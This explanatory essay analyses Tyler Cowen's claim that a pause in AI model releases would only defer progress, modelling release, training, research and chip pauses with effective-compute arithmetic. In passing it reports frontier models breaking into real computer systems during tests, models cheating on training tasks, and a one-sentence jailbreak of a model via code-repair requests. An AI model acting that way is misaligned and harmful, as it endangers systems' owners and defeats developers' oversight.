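# Would AI development speed up after a pause in model releases? Tyler Cowen's argument and its consequences for AI governance

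## What can be paused when people speak of an AI pause?

An AI pause is a temporary halt to some part of AI development. Most proposals would halt work on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A company can impose a pause on itself, competitors can agree on one, or a government can order it. Supporters want time for safety research and the law to catch up with what the models can do. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that merely stopping model releases would not really pause development, because investment in computing power would continue and development would leap forward once the pause ended. The strength of his argument depends on what stops, since an AI company does several kinds of work at once and halting one can leave the others almost unaffected.

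### How a frontier model comes about

AI development starts with compute, meaning the computing power used to train, test and run models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. Compute is often measured in H100 equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, when it drew about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

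Most research compute then goes into experiments. Researchers test an idea on small models and scale it up if it works. They also generate synthetic training data with existing models, and train full models that the company never releases. They are seeking algorithmic progress, which means better methods that get the same capability from less compute. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a company that doubles both can do what would earlier have taken four times as many chips.

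The final training run, which produces the named model, comes only after all this. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous collection of text to predict what comes next. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well.

Final training runs are a small part of developers' spending on research and development compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs for released models. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public, and final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of it, respectively. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars. The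 final runs' share of the actual calculations was probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, through failed jobs and waiting time.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, companies test the finished model and their employees use it, often as a coding agent. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, the independent evaluator METR had ten business days of access to the model, along with Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Companies typically keep their most advanced models in house for weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company used internally for at least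 six weeks before announcing it.

After release, the model uses compute each time it answers a customer, which is called inference. OpenAI serves around a billion people. According to Epoch AI, roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training; the year before, research had the larger share. If the final training runs still took a tenth of the research and training half, then what most people picture as "training an AI" used about 5% of OpenAI's compute. This figure is rough because it applies a 2024 ratio to 2025.

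Research and customers compete for the same chips. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model had left it short of capacity (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Companies mostly keep secret how they divide their compute from month to month. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that they publish audited figures, and gives an illustrative example in which 64% of the compute goes to making models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% sits idle. Most of the rest goes to misuse monitoring and to research that has little effect on capability. This division is much more lopsided than Epoch AI's even split for OpenAI.

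### Four things that can stop

A halt can fall on releases, on training, on capability research as a whole, or on the supply of chips.

| Kind of halt | What stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | New models reaching the public | Training, research, internal use of new models, chip purchases, sales of existing models |
| Training pause | The training of new frontier models | Smaller experiments, work on data, chip purchases, sales of existing models |
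| Halt in capability research | All work aimed at more capable models, training included | Safety research, chip purchases, sales of existing models |
| Halt in chip purchases or production | Growth in the stock of chips | All of the above, on the chips already in place |

A release pause restricts a company's work the least. Customers keep the models they have, and the company can continue everything that comes before a launch, including work on the model after next. It forgoes the income from a new product, but it keeps free the chips that a popular launch would have tied up, and its own researchers can use the unreleased model. Release can also be partial. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered new models to select partners first, as Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so a model can be in use outside the company while the public has no access to it.

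The effect of a training pause depends heavily on which runs it covers. By Denain and Wu's figures, a rule covering only the final training runs of released models would have left out about nine-tenths of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute. A stricter rule would also cover large models that companies train but never release. Under either rule, companies would continue to run small experiments and search for better methods. Companies' own pauses have been narrower still. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while continuing smaller training runs and evaluations, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

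Stopping capability research would also stop that search, but it is hard to say exactly where such research ends. Larsen and Dean include experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI to help with these. They also include work that serves both safety and capability, and they concede that there are many edge cases. For example, OpenAI treats a model's cheating on its training tasks as a safety problem, but a technique that prevents such cheating also makes the model a better product, so it would probably count as capability research under Larsen and Dean's definition. Even if capability research stopped, new chips would keep arriving and researchers could keep thinking and reading what others publish, which would contribute to later progress.

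A halt on chips works more slowly, because it limits growth and leaves present activity alone. Its effect also depends on who stops. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and older uses such as recommender systems. If only the leading developers stopped adding chips, manufacturers could sell to everyone else, and the leaders might rent those chips later. A halt in production would limit the world total, but developers could still train many models on existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that one million H100 equivalents are enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. OpenAI alone had more than that by the end of 2025. Better methods would also keep raising effective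 compute on the same hardware.

### Released models and unreleased ones

Release is the only one of these stages that the public sees, so public measures of AI progress mostly track released models. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score.

The merging solves a practical problem. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while: early models score close to zero on it, later ones close to 100%, and at either end it hardly tells one model from another. Epoch AI therefore fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which in its simplest form looks like this:

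expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the method can estimate all these numbers together and connect an old, easy test with a new, hard one through the models that took both. The paper also uses the method to estimate the speed of algorithmic progress, and its results are in line with earlier work.

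The Index's units are arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. When the Index began, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. The Index also has the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, for example. Individual scores are uncertain by several points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from about 159 to 166.

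In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best public score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. The 14-point rate gives a rough idea of how far a company's best internal model can be ahead of its best public one. A six-week delay, as with Mythos Preview, amounts to about 1.6 points, which is too small a difference to detect reliably on the Index. A one-year release pause, with internal work continuing at the usual rate, would amount to 14 points. That is more than the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which were released ten months apart, and by the early rule of thumb it corresponds to nearly three doublings of task length.

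All of this assumes that AI progresses as fast behind closed doors as it does in public, which outsiders can rarely check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did each give METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But developers can limit what evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, call for developers to report on the risks of internal use, as Maheshwari and colleagues describe, but such reports fall far short of public tests of the models.

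The gap between internal and public models may also persist. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that some employees of the two companies fear these models are too unsafe to release at all. If companies never released them, the public would be left with an older generation of models even though no one had declared a pause. The companies could still use the unreleased models to help build the next ones. For this reason, Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants a rule that companies may not use a model to develop its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days.

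These distinctions began to matter in practice in 2026. Models had broken into real computer systems, in some cases during tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) recounts that the White House planned to vet frontier models before wide release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to test them across the industry. The frontier companies signed a letter in favour of "pacing", or deliberately limiting the speed of development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival companies. Axios observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and that OpenAI was pausing some of its work, but that neither was stopping.

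## What does Tyler Cowen argue?

Tyler Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University and writes a daily blog and a column for the online publication The Free Press. He has opposed AI pauses since 2023, when the first prominent proposal for one appeared. He sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, which he disclosed in June 2026 when he criticised a government order against one of the company's models.

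Cowen claims that a pause in releases would be a pause only in appearance. The five steps below reconstruct his reasoning from a paraphrase, not from his own wording. The third step is an addition that connects the claim about investment with the claim about a leap.

1. AI companies stop releasing new models.
2. Investment in compute goes on.
3. The means of progress build up out of public view: more chips, better methods, and finished models that only the companies can use.
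4. When the pause ends, companies can use or sell all of this at once, and development leaps forward.
5. A pause therefore alters the outcome only if some change in the system outlasts it.

Cowen's argument depends mostly on the prediction that companies and their backers would keep paying for data centres during a pause, when no new model could earn the money back. If they cut their spending, less progress would build up and the leap after the pause would be smaller. There would still be some leap, because researchers could find better methods using the chips they already had.

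The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that what matters is where AI development ends up, not when it gets there. A government might want an extra year to repair weak points in its computer systems, and that year would have some value even if capability caught up completely afterwards. Someone could therefore accept Cowen's argument that capability would leap after a pause and still want the pause.

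The argument also does not count against a pause that brings lasting change. One reader took much the same view in the discussion under Nora Belrose's essay against pausing, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). The reader was not calling for a pause at the time, and thought one would be useful only if people used it to set up governance that still reduced risk after the pause ended.

### Three meanings of "accelerated"

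The claim that AI development would accelerate after a pause can mean that the public sees a sudden jump, that capability grows faster than it did before the pause, or that capability rises above the level it would have reached without a pause. These are easy to confuse because all three look like a sudden jump to someone who follows only public releases.

An invented example helps to separate them. Suppose a company's best model scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when a one-year pause begins. The company normally gains 14 points a year, the recent rate for the best public models. For simplicity, assume it normally releases each model as soon as it is ready.

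| Case | Best internal model when the pause ends | Public jump at that moment | Best model a year later | Gain in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 174 | None | 188 | 14 |
| Release pause, internal work unaffected | 174 | 14 | 188 | 14 |
| Training pause, old rate resumes | 160 | None | 174 | 14 |
| Training pause, full catch-up within a year | 160 | None | 188 | 28 |
| Release pause, internal work speeds up | Above 174 | Above 14 | Above 188 | 14 or more |

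The two training-pause cases follow AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which sketches two simple models of what happens when a leading lab stops doing bigger training runs and later resumes. In one, the lab catches up to an underlying curve of progress. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a one-year pause delays capability by exactly one year. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but does not claim to know where.

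With full catch-up, the company would gain 28 points in a year, twice its usual rate, and newspapers would reasonably call that an acceleration. But it would only reach the level it would have reached without the pause, and its models would have been weaker until then. Faster growth after a pause therefore doesn't prove that the pause made things worse overall. The speed itself may still do harm if institutions cope badly with a 28-point gain in one year.

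Cowen's argument best supports the plainest meaning of "speed up", which is a jump in what the public sees. If a release pause is a pause in appearance only, companies keep developing models at their usual pace while it lasts. The public would see no progress during the pause, then all the accumulated progress at once when it ends.

Any stronger version of the argument, in which development itself leaps after the pause, has to explain what the pause held back. The more the companies carry on as usual, the less that can be, because they are already running experiments on their new chips and using their new methods. It is hard to see how a release pause could both leave development almost unaffected and store up a large burst of real progress.

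Capability would need a further cause to rise above the no-pause path. Companies might shift chips from serving customers to research. Another possible cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. A company with no launches to prepare might put more of its staff and its best models to work on the next generation. Cowen takes the trend towards AI-built AI seriously. The Free Press introduced his early 2026 column, *An AI Breakthrough That Will Go Down in History*, by telling readers to watch what happens as AIs start building their own code. But the five steps include no such cause, so they give no reason to expect more capability after a pause than there would have been without it.

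The effect of a pause also depends on how it ends. AI Impacts asks whether a restriction would disappear suddenly, through reversal or evasion, or whether governments would lift it gradually. If the company in the example had to release its accumulated progress in four quarterly steps, each step would give the public 3.5 points on top of the company's ongoing progress. The public would catch up over a year instead of all at once.

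### The argument beside his other columns

Cowen comes closest to the claim about investment in an August 2026 column. A friend had asked in a group chat what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, and Cowen replied, "Not much." He was responding to fears of an AI bubble after the AI-oriented hedge fund Situational Awareness lost $35 billion in two weeks of July. He noted that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s, and that builders kept building homes after the housing bubble. He acknowledged that one or more AI companies might go bankrupt, but said the foundation on which they build their models would continue to exist and grow.

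That column is about bankruptcies, which differ from a release pause. When a company fails, its data centres pass to creditors or buyers who want to earn money from them, and its rivals can keep launching products. A release pause would leave every owner in place but cut off income from new models across the whole industry at once. The history Cowen cites is therefore better evidence that existing hardware would survive than that companies would keep ordering more. He also concedes in the column that economic and political circumstances will affect the exact speed of advance, though he expects the logic of the technology itself to matter more.

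People who fear AI often share Cowen's expectation about chips. Yglesias (2026) recounts in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has challenged them to turn their worries into predictions that one could invest on. Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from people concerned about AI safety was mostly optimistic, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well. The same challenge would be a fair test of Cowen's own view. If investors agreed that a release pause was only apparent, announcing one should do little damage to chip makers' share prices.

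Cowen's June 2026 column, *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, is harder to reconcile with the argument. The US government had ordered an export control that required Anthropic to withhold its new Fable 5 model from anyone who was not a US citizen, and in practice the company could comply only by taking the model down. Cowen wrote that the move "could cripple AI progress". Officials believed that users had partly "jailbroken" the model, meaning they had found a way round its safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #173*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to fix a piece of code, which could also expose the original flaw to an attacker. He thought the government was asking for the impossible, because a model that is good at repairing insecure code must also be good at finding the weaknesses in it.

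If keeping one frontier model from the public can cripple progress, then a pause in releases would actually slow progress, not just appear to. At least two differences between the order and a release pause could resolve this contradiction. First, on a literal reading, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and so reached into internal research. Second, it had no clear end. On the seventh day, Mowshowitz still put the chance that it would be over by July 1 at slightly less than even. A company has good reason to keep buying chips for its next model if it knows it can sell the model in six months, but much less if it can't tell whether it will ever be allowed to sell it.

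With either explanation, the argument would hold only for a pause that allows internal work to continue and that investors believe will end. A government that announced an open-ended halt might actually slow development, though perhaps in the way that alarmed Cowen in June.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *By Pausing AI, We’d Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) replied that such a delay would achieve very little. He expected it to politicise AI development, weaken US national security and perhaps drive talented people out of innovative American companies. He also asked what proof would be enough for work to resume, and feared that politicians might extend the delay indefinitely.

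Cowen's 2023 fear and his argument about a leap concern opposite outcomes, because development can leap only after a pause that ends. Together they imply that a pause would either end and achieve little or continue and be dangerous. But his 2023 column also weakens the idea that a pause leaves things as they were. If a pause drew in Congress and regulators and split the parties over AI, as Cowen predicted, that would be a lasting change in the system. Cowen would not welcome it, and it might well slow development for years after releases resumed.

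Cowen also opposes restrictions because of foreign competition. His March 2026 Free Press column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, ran with a summary saying that America's enemies would not slow down even if its government did. This objection is more general than his other argument because it does not depend on a build-up of compute. It would apply at least as strongly to a pause that did stop American development, but it fails if rival countries also pause.

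### Can capability leap while the economy barely moves?

Although Cowen warns of a leap, he expects AI to change the economy slowly. His first main reason is the Baumol-Bowen cost disease, named after the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. In sectors where productivity rises quickly, goods become cheap and people spend a smaller part of their income on them. Sectors where productivity hardly rises, such as schooling and much of health care, therefore become a larger part of the economy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that a big share of American output already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and that these sectors will be slow to adopt AI or use it well.

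The effect on growth is a matter of weights:

overall growth ≈ (share of fast sectors × their growth) + (share of slow sectors × their growth)

Suppose AI makes a fifth of the economy grow by 20% a year while the rest grows by 1%. Overall growth is then 4.8%. If falling prices shrink the fast part to a tenth of the economy, overall growth drops to 2.9%, even though the fast sectors are still growing by 20% a year. At a conference in New York in May 2026, Cowen suggested that human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising growth from roughly 2% to 2.5% a year. Over a decade, that would leave the economy 28% larger instead of 22%.

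Other economists who expect a great deal from AI also distinguish its capabilities from its effect on economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that an explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. That is about twice Cowen's estimate but far below what many in the industry predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of 10–15%.

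So AI capabilities can leap ahead while their economic effects arrive slowly. A better model can score higher on benchmarks the day a company finishes it, but a hospital has to buy it, fit it into its records system and persuade doctors to rely on it. A hospital that is still introducing last year's model loses little if next year's comes late. Cowen's reasoning therefore implies that a short release pause should do very little harm to slow sectors, and that most of the loss would fall on fast adopters such as software companies.

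Slow economic growth is less reassuring about danger. The government acted against Fable 5 because it might help people attack computer systems, and attackers don't have to wait for hospitals or schools to adopt AI. A 14-point jump on the Index might barely show up in the next year's national accounts but still give defenders much less time to prepare than a gradual rise would.

### The overhang objection of 2023

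The idea that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI progress is older than the debates of 2026. People raised it as an objection to the six-month letter, calling it compute overhang, a build-up of computing power that is not yet used for frontier training and that developers could use all at once. In *Pause For Thought*, an account of an online debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander (2023) reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month proposal, although thousands of people had signed the letter. He describes the letter as a diluted compromise that people signed to show support for one or another of the positions behind it.

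By Alexander's account, most participants thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would stop nothing. Once it ended, the world would be roughly where it had been, or somewhat worse off because of the overhang. A ban on large training runs does not stop chip makers, so when it ends, developers can train on much more computing power than they had when it began. A longer ban makes the possible jump larger, and may also make the ban harder to end, since a public that expects the jump has a reason to keep extending the ban.

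Belrose raised the overhang objection too, as part of a broader case against pausing. She doubted that countries could ever establish a global pause that achieved what its supporters wanted. Even if they could, she argued, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny too much. Cowen allows for an exception when a pause leads to changes that outlast it. Those institutions would be about the clearest example of such a change, but they are also what Belrose most wanted to avoid.

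In both versions of the objection, a rule stops one visible activity, the inputs to progress keep growing, and progress jumps when the rule ends. Both also depend on companies continuing to pay for chips whose best use is temporarily banned. That use was frontier training in the 2023 version, and it is the sale of new models in a release pause.

Under a training pause, developers have chips that they aren't allowed to use for frontier runs, and when the pause ends they still need months to train, test and release a model. Under a release pause, they keep using their chips, so there may be no compute overhang in the strict sense. Instead they accumulate finished models, which they could put on sale within days of the pause ending. The jump could therefore come sooner than after a training pause, and it would be more predictable, at least for anyone who knew what the companies had in house.

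The two kinds of pause also differ in who has to catch up. Another reader of Belrose's essay suggested that after a temporary slowdown, progress might gradually make up part of the lost ground, leaving powerful AI somewhat delayed. That is a real possibility after a training pause, because developers would be behind where they would have been without it. After a pure release pause, only the public would have to catch up, and it could do so on the day releases resume.

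The two kinds of pause also differ in who can work with new models. During a training pause, nobody has them, so safety researchers can study only older models and then face the jump along with everyone else. During a release pause, developers' own staff can study each new model once it is trained, and so can outside evaluators if a company gives them access. That should make the jump less dangerous than one of the same size after a training pause. A release pause would also give a few companies sole use of the world's most capable models while it lasted.

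## How could a pause lead to a leap?

How far AI development could leap after a pause depends on how fast chips, better methods and finished models build up during the pause. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that almost every way of slowing AI leaves one of these unused. For example, chips moved away from research can be moved back, and delaying deployment leaves finished models that nobody is using yet.

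### A model with two inputs

Effective compute is a convenient way to work out the size of the leap:

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

E(t) is effective compute at time t, C(t) is physical compute, and A(t) is the efficiency of the methods. Both C and A start at 1.

Suppose that C grows fourfold a year and A threefold, so that E grows twelvefold. These inputs are illustrative but not far from current estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because developers train for longer and use a larger share of their hardware for training. OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so fourfold growth suits a leading company better than the whole industry.

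Threefold growth in A may be an underestimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three separate estimates for large language models, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. That estimate is meant to include post-training, which most earlier ones largely missed. Like A here, it counts better training data as well as better algorithms.

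### Four pauses

**If only releases stop**, development continues at the same speed. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a six-month release pause hides 7 points of progress until releases resume. During those six months, effective compute inside the companies grows by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, as it would have without the pause.

**Training and research stop, but chip purchases continue.** After a year, C is 4 and A is still 1. The company can therefore use four times as much effective compute on the day work resumes, which is a real leap in development. On the no-pause path, however, it would have had twelve times as much. It still has to make up a factor of three, and at the usual rate that takes

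ln 3 / ln 12 ≈ 0.44 years,

or a little over five months. The company gets back nearly seven months of the lost year at once and remains about five months late.

When the pause ends, the company gets back computing capacity. "Stored compute" only means that it now owns more chips. A chip that sits idle for a year does not save up that year's calculations for later, and the company has lost the experiments it could have run.

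In this model, the remaining delay equals the length of the pause multiplied by the share of progress, measured on a log scale, that comes from methods. Other plausible inputs give the following results for a one-year pause.

| Growth of chips per year | Growth of methods per year | Effective compute when work resumes | Effective compute without the pause | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
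| 4× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 4.0 months |
| 5× | 3× | 5× | 15× | 4.9 months |
| 4× | 3× | 4× | 12× | 5.3 months |
| 2.5× | 3× | 2.5× | 7.5× | 6.5 months |
| 4× | 10× | 4× | 40× | 7.5 months |
| 2.5× | 10× | 2.5× | 25× | 8.6 months |

A halt in research delays AI for longer if methods would otherwise have improved faster, because methods are the part that the halt stops. If Epoch AI's tenfold guess is right, the delay would be longer than the illustrative inputs imply.

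All of this assumes that research stops. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a narrower limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies would keep looking for better methods while the limit was in force. A company that broke the limit, or any company once it ended, could quickly return to near the old trend. In the model, a one-year halt that covered only frontier training would leave both C and A at their no-pause levels, so the full twelvefold increase would be available when the halt ended. The delay would then be little more than the time needed to train the next model. If research continued at half its usual rate, A would reach √3, or about 1.7, and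 the remaining delay would be 2.7 months.

**Chip purchases stop too.** If neither C nor A grows for a year, effective compute does not change, and development resumes at the old rate, a full year late and without a leap.

Stopping the growth of C is harder than this suggests. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so work on many earlier projects would continue during a one-year ban on new orders. Chips would keep arriving during the pause, and the shortage would appear only later, when the data centres that were never ordered would have opened. If the ban also made chip makers put off expansion, the delay could exceed a year. Epoch AI puts the lead time at about two years for a major upgrade of a chip factory and four to five years for a new cutting-edge one. If chip design kept improving, it would help C keep growing, since AI chips have delivered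 about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023.

**Releases stop, and companies move chips from customers to research.** In Larsen and Dean's illustrative division of a company's compute, serving customers takes 19% and capability research 64%. Moving all of the customers' share to research would give research

(64 + 19) / 64 ≈ 1.30,

or about 30% more compute. Suppose that this lasts for six months and that methods also improve 30% faster, which is generous. By the end, C is 1.30 times its no-pause level and A about 1.18 times. Together they put effective compute about 50% above the no-pause path, a lead of two months, or 2.4 points on the Index. Once the chips go back to customers, only the better methods remain, and these are worth about three and a half weeks.

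Even that overstates the effect of an ordinary release pause, which frees only the chips that new launches would have used. A company that moved all the chips serving its customers to research would lose all its income from serving models. It would also lose some training data, because in Larsen and Dean's example part of the customers' work is used for training. But OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025, so it had proportionally more to move. Shifting a fifth of the customers' half would give research 20% more compute.

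### Can development end up ahead?

Each result follows from comparing the two inputs with what they would have been without the pause.

| Pause | Chips for research, relative to no pause | Methods, relative to no pause | Effective compute, relative to no pause | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, releases only | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| One year, training and research | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5.3 months late |
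| One year, chip purchases as well | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 12 months late |
| Six months, releases only, all customer compute moved to research | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.53 | 2 months early |

Development can rise above the no-pause path only if it has more chips for research or better methods than it would have had at the same date without a pause. Chips bought on the normal schedule do not count, because the company would have owned and used them anyway. Even the fourfold leap in the second row leaves development below the no-pause path.

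This also holds for any later speed-up, provided that progress depends only on the chips and methods a company has at the time. A company that had fallen behind could catch up with the no-pause path, perhaps very fast, but could not overtake it. It would first have to draw level, and it would then have the same chips and methods as it would have had without the pause, so it would progress at the same speed.

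Unless chips or staff were moved to research, development could therefore end up ahead only if the pause caused extra investment, for instance if a government responded by building its own data centres. Keeping investment at its old level would not be enough, and even that may be difficult during a pause. To make up completely for a year without research, a company would need to end the year with twelve times as many chips as it started with, instead of four times as many. Data centres take two years to build, so hardly anyone could add that many chips during the pause.

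Cowen's prediction of a leap in development itself therefore fits a training pause with continuing chip purchases better than it fits a release pause.

### What slows the use of stored compute

Even the fourfold leap would take time to arrive after a pause ended. With four times as many chips, a company can train a model of the old size in about a quarter of the time, but to get the full leap in capability it has to use four times the compute, which takes as long as before. If that run takes three months, the leap arrives at least three months after work resumes, plus time for testing. Training and testing would take just as long without a pause, but a company would usually have a new model under way already, whereas one that has trained nothing for a year has to start one.

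Experiments take time as well. Researchers can run many of them side by side, but they often need one result before they know what to try next. More chips do not help much if there are too few people to design experiments and interpret them. Economists often describe such limits with a formula in which two inputs can only partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies one to AI research. With equal weights for the two inputs, it is

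Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Forethought's example uses ρ = −0.2. If compute stays at 1, then even unlimited labour raises progress only to about 32 times its starting level.

The formula also limits the gains from adding chips without adding researchers, which matters more for a pause. If a company returns with four times the chips but no more researchers, Y rises only 1.9 times. The value of ρ is uncertain and the real relationship may be more complicated, but the pace of research would almost certainly grow by less than the number of chips. This limit applies to experiments, and a company could still use all its chips on one large training run.

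Such a run needs suitable data, and chips cannot supply all of it. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress in software to better data, including model-generated text and the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. Developers spend billions of dollars on data. If developers stopped working on data during a pause, they would return with more chips but the same data. They could use some of the chips to generate more, but they would still have to check its quality.

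The last limit is the difficulty of engineering at a new scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many ideas that work well on small models fail on large ones. Developers therefore have reason to grow in steps, testing how a method scales before they commit many more chips to it. A one-year pause that left them with four times as many chips would pose little difficulty, because frontier training runs grow by about that much in an ordinary year. A three-year pause at the same growth rate would leave them with 64 times as many. Nobody would know whether existing methods worked at that scale, and companies would probably approach it through several intermediate runs, so the leap after a long pause would be larger but more spread out.

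The leap could be bigger because some methods bring larger efficiency gains when a developer uses more compute. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times as large. Part of the growth in A may therefore come from using more chips, without any new research. If half of A's usual threefold growth (in logarithms) came from this effect, the leap after a year would be 6.9-fold instead of fourfold, and the remaining delay would shrink to 2.7 months. The experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how far the result applies to frontier training.

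### Task length and the growth of compute

So far the model has treated chips and methods as separate, but researchers need chips to find better methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include this link and conclude that the growth of AI capability is proportional to the growth of compute. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while research and training compute also grew at a steady rate.

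Their theory has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, and methods improve according to a standard economic equation for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

X is the compute used for experiments. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. When X grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of X. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress directly, through smaller training runs, and indirectly, through fewer experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

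The paper tests one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods are nearly the same and only the training compute differs. On logarithmic scales, a single slope relating training compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within combinations of family and benchmark, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the models had used their compute. Whitfill and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive, because they had only two families and the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models.

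They then apply the theory to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then be able to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggested. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates are probably too late. The Index's recent rise implies that task length doubles roughly every four months, much faster than the trend the paper used. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. This suggests that progress is not strictly proportional to compute growth, though experiments may have used more compute during that year.

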